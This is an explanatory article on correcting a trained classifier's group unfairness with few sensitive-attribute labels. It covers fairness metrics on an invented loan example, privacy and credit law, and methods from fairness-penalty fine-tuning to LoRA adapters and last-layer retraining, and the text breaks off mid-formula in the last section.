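# Few-shot fairness adaptation: making a trained classifier fairer with a handful of labelled sensitive-attribute samples

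## Fairness constraints, sensitive labels and the few-label setting

Few-shot fairness adaptation means correcting a trained classifier's unequal treatment of groups with a small number of examples whose sensitive attribute is known. A classifier assigns each case to a class, such as loan or no loan, blond or not blond. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that defines the groups whose treatment is compared. The correction is usually a few gradient steps, which are small changes to the model's weights, each in the direction that most reduces some measure of error on the examples. Researchers disagree about whether so little data can repair a model, partly because they use the words "fair" and "few" loosely.

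In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained an image network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Hair colour and sex together give four groups, of which blond men are the smallest, at about 1% of the images. When trained for accuracy alone, the network classified 94.6% of all test images correctly, but only 26.8% of those in its worst group. Overall accuracy barely reflects a failure of this kind, because a group with 1% of the data and a 73% error rate adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the overall error.

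CelebA includes the sex of everyone pictured, which is why researchers like it. A firm might have the same network and photographs, with hair colour labelled on all of them, but know the sex of only fifty people. The network is the base model, which is the trained classifier before any fairness correction. The fifty people are the adaptation set, the samples with known sensitive attributes that the firm will use to correct the model. If the firm picked them at random, the set more likely than not includes no blond men.

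### Four measures from one table of decisions

The literature offers several criteria for whether a classifier has become fairer. A small invented example is enough to compute the four that matter most here. In it, a bank's classifier has decided on 150 loan applications, and the bank later learns who would have repaid.

| Applicants | Number | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay | 60 | 54 | 6 |
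| Men who would default | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Women who would repay | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Women who would default | 30 | 3 | 27 |

Ŷ = 1 means the classifier accepts an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and A is 0 for women and 1 for men. The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups in whichever rate we choose to compare.

Demographic parity requires that groups receive positive decisions at equal rates:

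P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The bank accepts 62 of 100 men and 15 of 50 women, so the acceptance rates are 0.62 and 0.30 and the gap is 0.32. Some papers report a ratio instead. *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML* (Slack, Friedler and Givental, 2020) divides the protected group's rate by the other group's, which gives 0.48 here, well below the four-fifths minimum in a common American rule of thumb. Differences and ratios can lead to different conclusions. Acceptance rates of 1% and 2% differ by only one percentage point but have a ratio of 0.5, so a gap in one study is not directly comparable with a ratio in another.

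Equal opportunity looks only at the people who truly belong to the positive class, and requires that every group of them be accepted at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

This is the true positive rate. It is 54/60 = 0.90 for men and 12/20 = 0.60 for women, a gap of 0.30.

Equalized odds adds the same demand for the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank accepts:

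P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The false positive rates are 8/40 = 0.20 for men and 3/30 = 0.10 for women. There are now two gaps, 0.30 and 0.10, and researchers have to state whether they report the larger, the average or the sum.

Worst-group accuracy is not a gap at all. It is the lowest accuracy over the groups, where a group is a combination of true class and attribute value:

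min over y and a of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a)

The four accuracies, in table order, are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.90. The worst-group accuracy is therefore 0.60, for women who would repay.

### Why success on one measure does not carry to another

Suppose that the bank repairs the model perfectly in the sense of equalized odds, raising women to the men's rates of 0.90 and 0.20. It then accepts 18 of the 20 women who would repay and 6 of the 30 who would default, or 24 of 50. Women's acceptance rate is 0.48, men's is still 0.62, and demographic parity fails by 0.14. This is no accident of the numbers. In any group the acceptance rate equals TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and p is the share of the group that would repay. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their acceptance rates differ by

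(TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₀)

which is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 in the example. The product vanishes only if the two groups repay at the same rate, or if the classifier accepts good and bad applicants alike and is useless. Going the other way fares no better. To match the men's 62% the bank must accept 31 women, only 20 of whom would repay, so at least 11 would-be defaulters come in and the women's false positive rate rises to at least 0.37.

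A classifier can also satisfy equalized odds without improving worst-group accuracy. The bank could close both gaps by treating men as badly as it now treats women, accepting 36 of the 60 who would repay and 4 of the 40 who would default. Equalized odds would then hold exactly, but worst-group accuracy would stay at 0.60, overall accuracy would fall from 83% to 74%, and no woman would be better off. A study that reports only a shrinking gap does not rule this out.

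The choice among these measures is partly moral. Mao and colleagues reject demographic parity because it does not distinguish qualified from unqualified people within a group. Others use it for lack of a better option, since it does not require knowing who would have repaid a loan, which a bank never observes for the applicants it refused.

The names of fairness metrics can also be misleading. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (Jung, Chun and Moon) measures a "disparity of equal opportunity", but it compares the groups' accuracy within every true class, not just the positive one. With two classes, this is equalized odds. The paper reports both the maximum gap over classes (0.30 for the bank) and the average (0.20).

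An experiment by Slack and colleagues suggests that fairness measures can respond differently when the population changes. They trained two networks on COMPAS, a set of records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, one for parity and the other for equal opportunity. They then made 2,000 copies of the data with shifted averages, recorded on which copies each network stopped counting as fair, and fitted a simple points score to predict this. When the defendants' mean age rose by three years, the score predicted unfairness for the parity network but not for the equal opportunity network. However, this contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two networks were different models and the threshold for "fair" was 80% for parity and 60% for equal opportunity.

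### Why the labels are missing

All four measures need the attribute A, which is often unavailable in practice. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them at for-profit technology companies and four-fifths of them working in the United States. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Virtually every company that collected its own data had sex and age, but data on race was rare outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, so most practitioners never tested their systems for racial bias.

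Privacy law explains part of this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include race but not sex or age. Few interviewees thought the regulation forbade collection outright, but their legal teams preferred to avoid it, and requests for new data often failed over whether the data was necessary. Fear of liability also discouraged collection, because a company that measures a disparity and has no plan to remove it has created evidence against itself.

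People may also be unwilling to disclose sensitive attributes. One participant from American finance reported very low response rates to optional surveys, and one from a social media company found that users distrusted the purpose of the question. Low response rates shrink the adaptation set and may bias it, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Collecting labels takes time and money. Jung and colleagues point out that a person usually has to label the attribute in each image by hand, and Andrus and colleagues heard of companies abandoning data collection because of the expense and delay.

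US law requires mortgage lenders to collect demographic data but nearly bars other lenders from doing so. *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's bank examination manual, explains that a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless a law requires the information, with narrow exceptions such as a self-test. Some lenders instead estimate race from surname and address, but they keep the estimates from the engineers and give them to a compliance team, which tests finished models and sends back the ones that fail. This is awkward for few-shot adaptation, which requires someone who is allowed to use the model and the labels together, because a "fail" verdict provides no gradient for adjusting the model.

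The legal pressure to correct a disparity can also change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, issued a final rule on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for unequal results without intent to discriminate.

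### The rule now in force in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which governed the use of special-category data against bias, and inserted a new Article 4a. The old provision covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. The new one lets providers and deployers of all AI systems and models process special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. For those it newly covers, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Under the article, this extension creates no obligation to look for bias. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026 and notes that the legislators rejected the European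 Commission's proposal for a weaker test of plain necessity.

Six conditions apply. The organisation must be unable to achieve the same purpose with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data and protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation. It must restrict and document access, and keep other parties from receiving or seeing the data. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

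Several of these directly affect the few-label setting. A test of strict necessity favours small adaptation sets, since a firm that could manage with two hundred labels will struggle to justify twenty thousand. The ban on transfer means that a client who holds the labels cannot pass them to the vendor who built the model, although the vendor can send the model to the client to be corrected there. The duty to delete causes more difficulty, because a firm that has corrected its model and destroyed the labels cannot use them a year later to check whether the correction still holds.

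An annotated copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists the special categories it covers: race and ethnicity, health, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, sexual orientation and sex life, political views, religion or philosophy, and trade union membership. Sex and age are not on the list. The firm with the hair-colour model would therefore face only the ordinary rules on personal data, but it would need Article 4a if its attribute were race. Most experiments on image models use sex, so they study one of the attributes that are legally easiest to obtain.

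### Where one can intervene

A developer can try to reduce a fairness gap at four points. Before training, they can rebalance or alter the training set. During training, they can change the training itself, usually by adding a fairness penalty, a differentiable term in the loss that grows with the gap on the data at hand. After training, they can alter the model's weights or change how its scores become decisions, for example by setting a separate acceptance threshold for each group.

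Few-shot adaptation adjusts the weights of a trained model. It uses tools from fair training but starts from a model that already performs well on average, and it needs neither the original training run nor attribute labels for the original training set. Mao and colleagues stress that fair training produces a model that does not need anyone's attribute when making decisions, and few-shot adaptation shares this advantage. Group thresholds do need the attribute at that stage. This difference is decisive in American lending because, according to the FDIC manual, a creditor may not consider race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. The hiring firms interviewed by Andrus and colleagues similarly used carefully collected demographic data to correct a model before release, but used none in the running system.

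The term "post-processing" has no settled meaning. Jung and colleagues describe it as modifying a trained model, which would include fine-tuning (training the model's weights further). Here it means changing only the model's decisions and leaving its weights as they are.

### Few steps, few labels, few samples

"Few-shot" and "data-efficient" can refer to at least four shortages. A method may take few gradient steps, which saves only computing time, since even a single step can use a hundred thousand labelled people. It may need few attribute labels, which is the shortage that the law and the surveys create. It may need few class labels, as when a hospital knows every patient's sex but has a confirmed diagnosis for only some. Or there may be few samples of any kind, because the task is new or the place is small.

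Slack and colleagues combine several of these in what they call K-shot fairness. Their model takes one gradient step on K examples from a new task, with K equal to 5 or 10, and has no other data from that task. In their experiment on crime rates in American communities, each state was a task. The model had few labels from the new state but had already trained on 25 other states with race data for every community. Their K counts examples in total, whereas image recognition usually counts K per class, so a "5-shot" result with two classes may rest on five examples or ten.

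Jung and colleagues study nearly the opposite situation, in which every training image has a class label, only a fraction have group labels, and the number of gradient steps is not restricted. They tested an established fair-training method on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with ethnicity as the attribute and group labels for 10% of the images. The method produced a less fair classifier than ordinary training with no fairness measure. However, it was trained on only the labelled tenth of the images, while ordinary training used all of them, so part of its failure may come from having fewer samples. Few-shot adaptation starts from a base model that has already learned from the whole data set, so the result is a reason for caution but not proof that adaptation with few labels would fail in the same way.

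The numbers of attribute labels in the literature fall into rough bands.

| Attribute labels | An instance |
|---|---|
| About 5 to 10 | Slack and colleagues: 10 communities from a new state |
| Some hundreds | Mao and colleagues: 428 images, 107 from each of four groups |
| Thousands | The fully labelled validation split of a large image benchmark |
| A tenth of the training set | Jung and colleagues: the lowest share of group labels in their comparison |

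The last band is a proportion, so it can mean a lot of labels. A tenth of 20,000 images is 2,000 labels, and a tenth of 200,000 is 20,000. The firm with the hair-colour model has "some dozens" of labels, which puts it between the first two rows, where there is less evidence. One piece of evidence comes from LAFTR, which Slack and colleagues compared with their own method. LAFTR learns a fair encoding of the data and then trains a new classifier on it. With 10 examples from the new state, it produced nothing useful. It gave reasonable results with 30 and matched their method with 50, but only after 100 passes over those examples.

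Sets with the same number of labels can also take different amounts of work to collect. The 428 images used by Mao and colleagues include the same number from every group, but blond men make up only 1% of the collection. Someone who drew photographs at random and marked the sex in each would have to go through about 10,700 of them to find 107 blond men. Someone who already had the hair labels could search only the blond pictures and finish much sooner.

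## Fine-tuning the whole network against a fairness penalty

The most direct way to use an adaptation set is to resume training on it with a fairness penalty added to the loss. The argument is that the base model has already learned most of what it needs. The CelebA network can recognise hair, and its failures on blond men plausibly come from relying on cues correlated with being a woman, such as make-up. Reducing that reliance should take far less data than learning to recognise hair.

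Changing the weights can also change how the model ranks people within a group, whereas group thresholds only change how many are accepted. Suppose a bank's model scores a woman who would default above a woman who would repay, because the first works in a trade that mostly employs men. Any threshold for women that accepts the second also accepts the first. Gradient descent can reverse their order by lowering the weight on the trade.

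### The penalty and its gradient

A logistic model gives a person with features x the score s = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), a number between 0 and 1, where w is the list of weights. A neural network for two classes usually ends in the same way, except that x is then a list of features computed by the earlier layers. The loss has two parts:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)] + λg², with g = s̄₁ − s̄₀

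The sum is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is large when the model gives low scores to people in the positive class or high scores to people in the negative class. The gap g is the difference between the mean scores of group 1 and group 0, and λ sets the weight on the gap. This version aims at demographic parity. The equal opportunity version takes the means only over people with y = 1, and the equalized odds version also adds a second squared gap for people with y = 0.

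The derivative of s with respect to the weights is s(1 − s)x, so the chain rule gives

∇(g²) = 2g × [mean of s(1 − s)x over group 1 − mean of s(1 − s)x over group 0]

In a deep network, backpropagation carries the same calculation through the earlier layers, and every weight changes a little.

The factor s(1 − s) matters a lot when there are few samples. It is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a score of 0.01 or 0.99, so people with scores near 0.5 dominate the penalty's gradient. A blond man whom the network confidently calls dark-haired contributes almost nothing to it, although the correction is meant to fix such mistakes. His cross-entropy gradient, (s − y)x, is close to its largest, so much of the fix for confident mistakes has to come from the cross-entropy term.

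The fairness measures count decisions, but the penalty uses mean scores. If a small change in the weights lifts an applicant's score from 0.40 to 0.41 and the threshold is 0.5, the bank still refuses them and the acceptance rate stays the same. The rate jumps when a score crosses the threshold, and its slope is zero everywhere else. Gradient descent can't use a zero slope, so researchers replace the count with a smooth surrogate such as the mean score.

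The surrogate penalty can be zero even when the model accepts two groups at different rates. If the first group has scores of 0.55 and 0.55 and the second has 0.95 and 0.15, both means are 0.55, so the penalty is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts everyone in the first group and half of the second.

### One step by hand

This example uses four invented people, each with two features, a core feature that determines the true label and a proxy that only marks the group. The base model has weights (2, 1) on these features, so it uses the proxy even though it should not.

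| Features (core, proxy) | Group | Score before | s(1 − s) | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.943 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.133 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.867 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.057 |

The mean scores are 0.611 for group 1 and 0.389 for group 0, a gap g of 0.22. The mean of s(1 − s)x is ½[0.045 × (1, 1) + 0.197 × (−1, 1)] = (−0.076, 0.121) for group 1 and (0.076, −0.121) for group 0. The difference is (−0.151, 0.242), and multiplying it by 2g = 0.443 gives the gradient of the squared gap, (−0.067, 0.107).

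A step of size 5 on the squared gap alone subtracts five times this gradient from the weights, which become about (2.34, 0.46). The gap falls from 0.22 to 0.08. The proxy weight drops by more than half. The core weight rises because the two people whose scores move most easily are a member of group 1 with a low core value and a member of group 0 with a high one. A larger core weight lowers the first person's score and raises the second's, which narrows the gap.

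The example shows little more than that the arithmetic works. At a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts one person from each group both before and after the step, so the step changes no decisions. At a threshold of 0.25, the same step would remove an acceptance gap of one half.

The four points also cannot show that the penalty caused the improvement. If the true label is 1 exactly when the core feature is 1, a step of the same size on the cross-entropy alone moves the weights to (2.79, 0.45) and cuts the gap to 0.05, which is smaller than the gap achieved with the penalty. Because the four points are group-balanced, the proxy carries no information about the label, and ordinary training reduces its weight. If the set contained only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where core and proxy always agree, a cross-entropy step would raise the proxy weight. An experiment that fine-tunes on balanced data with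 a penalty should therefore also fine-tune on the same data without one.

The largest omission is a test on other people. We measured the result on the same four people we used to fine-tune the network, so we don't know how the new weights affect anyone else.

### A fixed penalty and a true constraint

With a fixed penalty, the developer has to find a suitable λ by trial on labelled data. Near the solution, closing the gap usually reduces accuracy somewhat. If each unit of gap closed adds c to the cross-entropy, the total loss with a squared penalty is lowest at g = c/(2λ). With c = 0.1, setting λ to 1 leaves a gap of 0.05 and setting it to 5 leaves 0.01. Because a squared penalty weakens as the gap shrinks, it stops short of zero whenever closing the gap raises the cross-entropy.

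With a constraint, the developer chooses the gap they will tolerate and the algorithm adjusts the pressure. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, give each group k its own multiplier. After every batch they compute a fairness level F_k, which is positive if the model favours the group relative to the whole population and negative if it disadvantages the group, and update the multiplier:

λ_k ← λ_k + ηF_k

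Maheshwari and Perrot set η to 0.01. The multipliers determine how much each group's errors count in the loss, so errors on a disadvantaged group count more and more as long as the disadvantage lasts. Updating a multiplier doesn't require a derivative, so they can compute F_k from the model's actual decisions. They need a surrogate only when updating the model, where they use cross-entropy in place of the number of errors.

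Suppose a fairness constraint aims for equal accuracy on two groups of the same size, and the model's error rates on them are 10% and 30%. Each group's errors start with a weight of 0.5 in the loss, and each update moves these weights by 0.001. After ten updates the weights are 0.49 and 0.51, and if the gap stayed the same, the favoured group's weight would take 500 updates to reach zero. At this rate, a handful of gradient steps with the constraint is hardly different from ordinary fine-tuning.

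The weight can also be negative, in which case training rewards errors on the favoured group. Maheshwari and Perrot allow this deliberately and prove that exact equality of accuracy sometimes requires it. They connect negative weights with "leveling down", as when the bank closed both of its gaps by treating men as badly as women. They suggest tolerating a small gap as a first step towards avoiding this problem.

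A constraint is riskier than a mild penalty when labels are scarce. With 25 men and 25 women, each accepted about half the time, the difference in acceptance rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. A mild penalty reduces such a gap somewhat, but a constraint's multiplier keeps growing until the gap is gone, whether or not it exists in the population. Maheshwari and Perrot warn that estimates become unreliable with only a few samples per group, and that the model may then be fair on its training set but not on new examples.

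FairGrad was tested by fine-tuning ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on UTKFace to predict gender, with race as the sensitive attribute. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 0.869 and a parity gap of 0.045, while FairGrad gave 0.840 and 0.011. On a second task, predicting age under equalized odds, the gap fell from 0.084 to 0.051 and accuracy from 0.687 to 0.649. The experiment does not test whether the method works with only a handful of attribute labels, because UTKFace has 23,708 images, all tagged with race, which leaves thousands of labels even after setting aside a test set.

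Some details make these numbers harder to interpret. The gap is each group's distance from the whole population, averaged over groups, so for two groups it would be half the difference between them. The comparison uses two separately fine-tuned networks, not one finished classifier before and after repair. The size of the accuracy loss may also partly reflect model selection, because Maheshwari and Perrot pick the fairest model whose validation accuracy is within three percentage points of the best. On the gender task, the loss was 2.9 points.

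They also varied the batch size from 8 to 2,048 on CelebA, using a linear model, and got a fair classifier every time, with slightly steadier results for large batches. This suggests that the method tolerates noisy updates, but it is little evidence that the method works with few labels. The batches of 8 came from a training set of roughly 120,000 images, and the multipliers averaged out the noise over thousands of batches, which they couldn't do with an adaptation set of only 8 people.

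### Intra-processing

Before FairGrad, *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) introduced the term "intra-processing" for methods that take a trained model and a data set, typically not the one used for training, and produce a new model with fairer predictions, usually by changing the weights. The paper scores a model by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the positive and negative classes, if its bias is below 0.05, and gives it zero otherwise. A classifier that accepts everybody has no bias and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so any method can score 0.5 by producing one.

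This objective has no usable gradient, and Savani and colleagues tried three ways to work around that. The simplest, random perturbation, multiplies every weight in the network by a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. It then picks the best decision threshold, scores the result on the validation set, repeats the process many times and keeps the best-scoring network. Layer-wise optimization guides the search by fitting regression trees that predict the score from the weights, then using them to choose which weights to try next. This is too slow for a whole network, so it works on one layer at a time and keeps the best result.

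Adversarial fine-tuning does use gradients. It adds a critic, a second network that takes the features of a whole minibatch from the layer before last and predicts the model's bias on that minibatch. Savani and colleagues first train the critic against the measured bias of minibatches drawn at random with replacement. They then hold it fixed and train the model on the loss

max{1, λ(|μ̂| − ε + δ) + 1} × cross-entropy

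where μ̂ is the predicted bias, ε is the bound of 0.05 and δ is a safety margin. While the predicted bias stays below ε − δ the factor is 1 and training is ordinary. Above that point the factor grows with the bias, and since the critic is differentiable, gradient descent can reduce it. The two kinds of training alternate.

The critic can target any group fairness measure, which is an advantage over a hand-written penalty, but it adds no information beyond what is in the adaptation set. If that set has fifty people, every minibatch is drawn from the same fifty, and the critic learns to predict the bias on them. Random perturbation has a similar weakness, because the network that scores best out of many on a small set is likely to have done so by chance.

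Savani and colleagues used much larger labelled sets. Their data included COMPAS, with race and sex as the sensitive attributes; Adult, a 1994 US census extract for predicting incomes above $50,000, with the same two attributes; and a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing records, with age above or below 25. For the correction, they used a validation set containing a fifth of each dataset, or about 2,000 labelled people for COMPAS and 9,000 to 10,000 for each of the others. For CelebA, they used on the order of 10,000 images, with skin tone as the attribute. A pretrained classifier supplied most of the skin-tone labels. They dropped every image on which it was less than 70% confident and checked 1,000 of the remaining labels by hand.

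### How much bias depends on the random seed

Before correcting anything, Savani and colleagues trained the same network ten times on each tabular data set, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs. Average odds is the mean of the true positive gap and the false positive gap, and its sign shows which group the gap favours.

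| Data set and attribute | Average odds gap | Equal opportunity gap | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | −0.084 ± 0.012 | −0.082 ± 0.017 | −0.198 ± 0.011 | 0.855 ± 0.002 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.011 ± 0.027 | −0.009 ± 0.051 | 0.047 ± 0.015 | 0.901 ± 0.002 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.138 ± 0.017 | 0.194 ± 0.027 | 0.168 ± 0.016 | 0.669 ± 0.006 |

They describe the spread in bias as an order of magnitude larger than the spread in accuracy. That is roughly right for the bank data, but the ratio ranges from under 3 for parity on COMPAS to about 25 for equal opportunity on the bank data. Some of the difference is expected, because a fairness gap compares rates in two subgroups, each smaller than the whole test set, and so varies more than overall accuracy does.

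On the bank data, the equal opportunity gap averages about one percentage point with a standard deviation of five, so which age group the model favours depends on the seed. Someone who corrects a single network and sees the gap fall by three points cannot tell how well the method would work on another network with the same accuracy.

Savani and colleagues also looked for the weights responsible for the bias. They made 1,000 randomly perturbed versions of each of ten networks and fitted a linear model that predicted the parity gap from the perturbations, with an R² of 0.86. A small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the bias, and these weights were different in each network. Since nobody knows beforehand which weights matter, this is an argument for letting the whole network change, but a weak one. A network's hidden units have no fixed order, so two networks could work the same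 way with the relevant weights in different places.

### The comparison with post-processing

The main experiment compared the three methods, and an older adversarial method adapted for the purpose, with three forms of post-processing. Reject option classification flips decisions for people in the protected group whose scores are near 0.5. Equalized odds post-processing flips some decisions to equalize the groups' error rates, and a calibrated variant adds randomness by group. Savani and colleagues ran all the methods on five networks per tabular data set and allowed each method about 30 minutes.

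They concluded that changing the weights worked significantly better, sometimes even on the measure for which a post-processing method had been designed. They acknowledged that the comparison favoured their own methods, which directly optimised the score used for the ranking, whereas the post-processing methods only minimised their own fairness measures. Later work favoured group thresholds, so the 2020 result is not conclusive.

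The CelebA results need even more care. The table strikes out scores whose bias was not below 0.05, so balanced accuracy alone does not rank the methods. For the task of predicting whether someone looks young, the uncorrected networks had balanced accuracies of 0.82 to 0.83 over three seeds. Adversarial fine-tuning reached 0.91 to 0.92, random perturbation 0.78 to 0.80, and layer-wise optimization 0.75 to 0.89. Equalized odds post-processing scored highest, at 0.98, but it is hard to see how a rule that only revises a network's decisions could raise its accuracy that far from 0.82. On the smiling task, the same method had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 but a bias of 0.48, nearly ten times the limit.

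Savani and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning did better than the two simpler methods on CelebA, but all three tended to do well on the tabular data. In the NeurIPS reviews of their paper, *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), two of the four reviewers doubted that the complicated methods gained much over random perturbation, and one of them still doubted this after reading the CelebA results. If random changes to the weights do nearly as well as gradient-based ones on small tabular datasets, part of the benefit probably comes from using labelled data to select among many models.

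Savani and colleagues had difficulty keeping the bias under the bound on test data for the tabular datasets, even though these had thousands of labelled people. They attributed this to "not enough rows", although regularization helped. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and acceptance rates near one half, the standard error of the gap between those rates is about 2.2 percentage points, so a model that just meets a five-point bound on one sample will often miss it on the next. With 25 people in each group, the standard error is nearly three times the bound. A later attempt to fine-tune on held-out chest X-rays failed outright.

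One NeurIPS reviewer found the motivation convincing, because an organisation that uses a model often cannot get the data on which another organisation trained it. But the reviewer asked how large the validation set had to be, since the methods will not work if it is too small, and if it is large the user may be able to train a fair network from scratch. The published paper reports no experiment that varies the size of the set.

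### Low-rank adapters

Since 2020 the models that people fine-tune have grown, and updating every weight now takes a lot of compute and memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. With d = k = 768 and r = 4, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The correction can still change layers deep in the network, and one organisation can send it to another as a small separate file.

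Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) used that separateness in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*. In their set-up, a developer has images with task labels, and a compliance officer has other images with sex labels. They may exchange adapters, but not data or the final layer that turns features into predictions. American lenders are in a similar position when their compliance teams keep race estimates away from the engineers. The privacy is only partial, because an adapter trained to predict sex contains some information about the officer's data, and Kamalaruban and colleagues propose work on stronger guarantees.

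They compared three ways of using the officer's adapter. Sensitive unlearning subtracts it from the model before the developer trains on the task. Adversarial training alternates between the two parties, and trains the officer's adapter to make sex harder to predict. The orthogonality loss leaves the officer's adapter fixed and adds a penalty that is meant to keep the developer's adapter from using the same directions in weight space. (As printed, the formula penalises the distance of the product of the two adapters from the identity matrix, whereas orthogonality would require a product of zero. This may be a slip in the text, but anyone who wants to reproduce the method should check it.)

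The best result was on recognising baldness in CelebA. The orthogonality loss reduced the true positive gap between men and women from 0.433 to 0.017, and accuracy rose slightly, from 0.983 to 0.986. The parity gap hardly changed, from 0.086 to 0.085, as expected when nearly all the bald people are men. However, the baseline classified only about 0.03% of women as bald, which is at most about ten of the 30,390 test images, so the women's true positive rate depends on very few people. The baseline gap also had a standard deviation of 0.18 over three seeds.

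The other tasks had less room for improvement. The true positive gap for smiling stayed at 0.042, and the gap for age on UTKFace rose from 0.070 to 0.076. Adversarial training also narrowed the gap for baldness, to 0.025, but its precision fell from 0.58 to 0.30, so about seven in ten people it classified as bald were not.

Kamalaruban and colleagues trained few weights but used many labels. They made five passes over 70% of each data set, or about 14,000 images from UTKFace and 142,000 from CelebA, which on CelebA is close to 2,800 gradient steps. They also trained the adapters while the network was learning the task, so they produced fair classifiers from a general-purpose network rather than repairing a finished classifier.

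Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, applied adapters to models that write text about medical images, such as a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray. Acceptance rates don't apply to this task, so they define the gap as the difference in text quality between the best-served and worst-served groups. Their penalty acts on the model's internal features, from which a small classifier first learns to predict the patient's age, race or sex. They then freeze the classifier and train the adapters to reduce the difference between the average log-probability it gives to a patient's true attribute from that patient's own image and the average it gives from other patients' images. When the difference is zero, the classifier does no better on average with the patient's own image than with another patient's.

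Bhosale and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups on X-rays and skin images, along with better equity-scaled scores. An equity-scaled score divides overall quality by one plus the gap. For a quality measure between 0 and 1, the score mostly reflects overall quality, so the gaps themselves are better evidence of fairness. For example, with a quality of 0.50, halving the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the score from 0.455 to 0.476, and so does improving quality to 0.524 with the gap unchanged.

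This study used more attribute labels than any other here. Its training sets had about 400,000 chest X-rays from one collection and 87,000 from another, all with demographic data, and its skin-image collection has 10,015 pictures. On the larger X-ray collection, several existing models did worse for white patients, even though they are the largest group. Bhosale and colleagues also found that an adversarial method with a separately pretrained classifier made the model lose clinical knowledge, which is a risk with any correction that can change the whole network.

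Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, applied the low-rank idea to the final layer only and froze every earlier layer. They trained small networks on 60% of the Adult data and fine-tuned them on the other 40%, about 18,000 people whose sex was known. Fine-tuning could make even a network trained for demographic parity treat the sexes differently again. They then estimated how much each weight in the final layer mattered for predictions about women and about men, and found that the important weights differed. Their method averages the two sets of importance scores, uses the average to compress the final layer into two thinner ones, and trains only those.

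## Retraining only the last layer

Zhang and Zhou trained only the final layer so that they had fewer weights to train. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A stronger reason to leave the earlier layers alone is that these features may already be good enough. A network that fails on blond men might have good features for hair colour but put too much weight on make-up. A developer could then keep the features and refit the final weights on a small group-balanced set, where being a woman no longer predicts blond hair.

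Retraining only the last layer leaves far fewer weights to learn. ResNet-50, the image network in many of the experiments below, has over 20 million weights, but only 2,048 features reach its final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) called the method deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They call a feature spurious, as opposed to core, if it only happens to correlate with the true label in the training data.

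### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way, without attribute labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the others.
3. Run held-out images through the frozen network, record their features, and rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Keep every held-out image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
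5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the features, with a penalty on large weights.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new draws, and average the weights.

The fit in step 5 minimises

(1/n) Σ cross-entropy + τ Σ |wⱼ|

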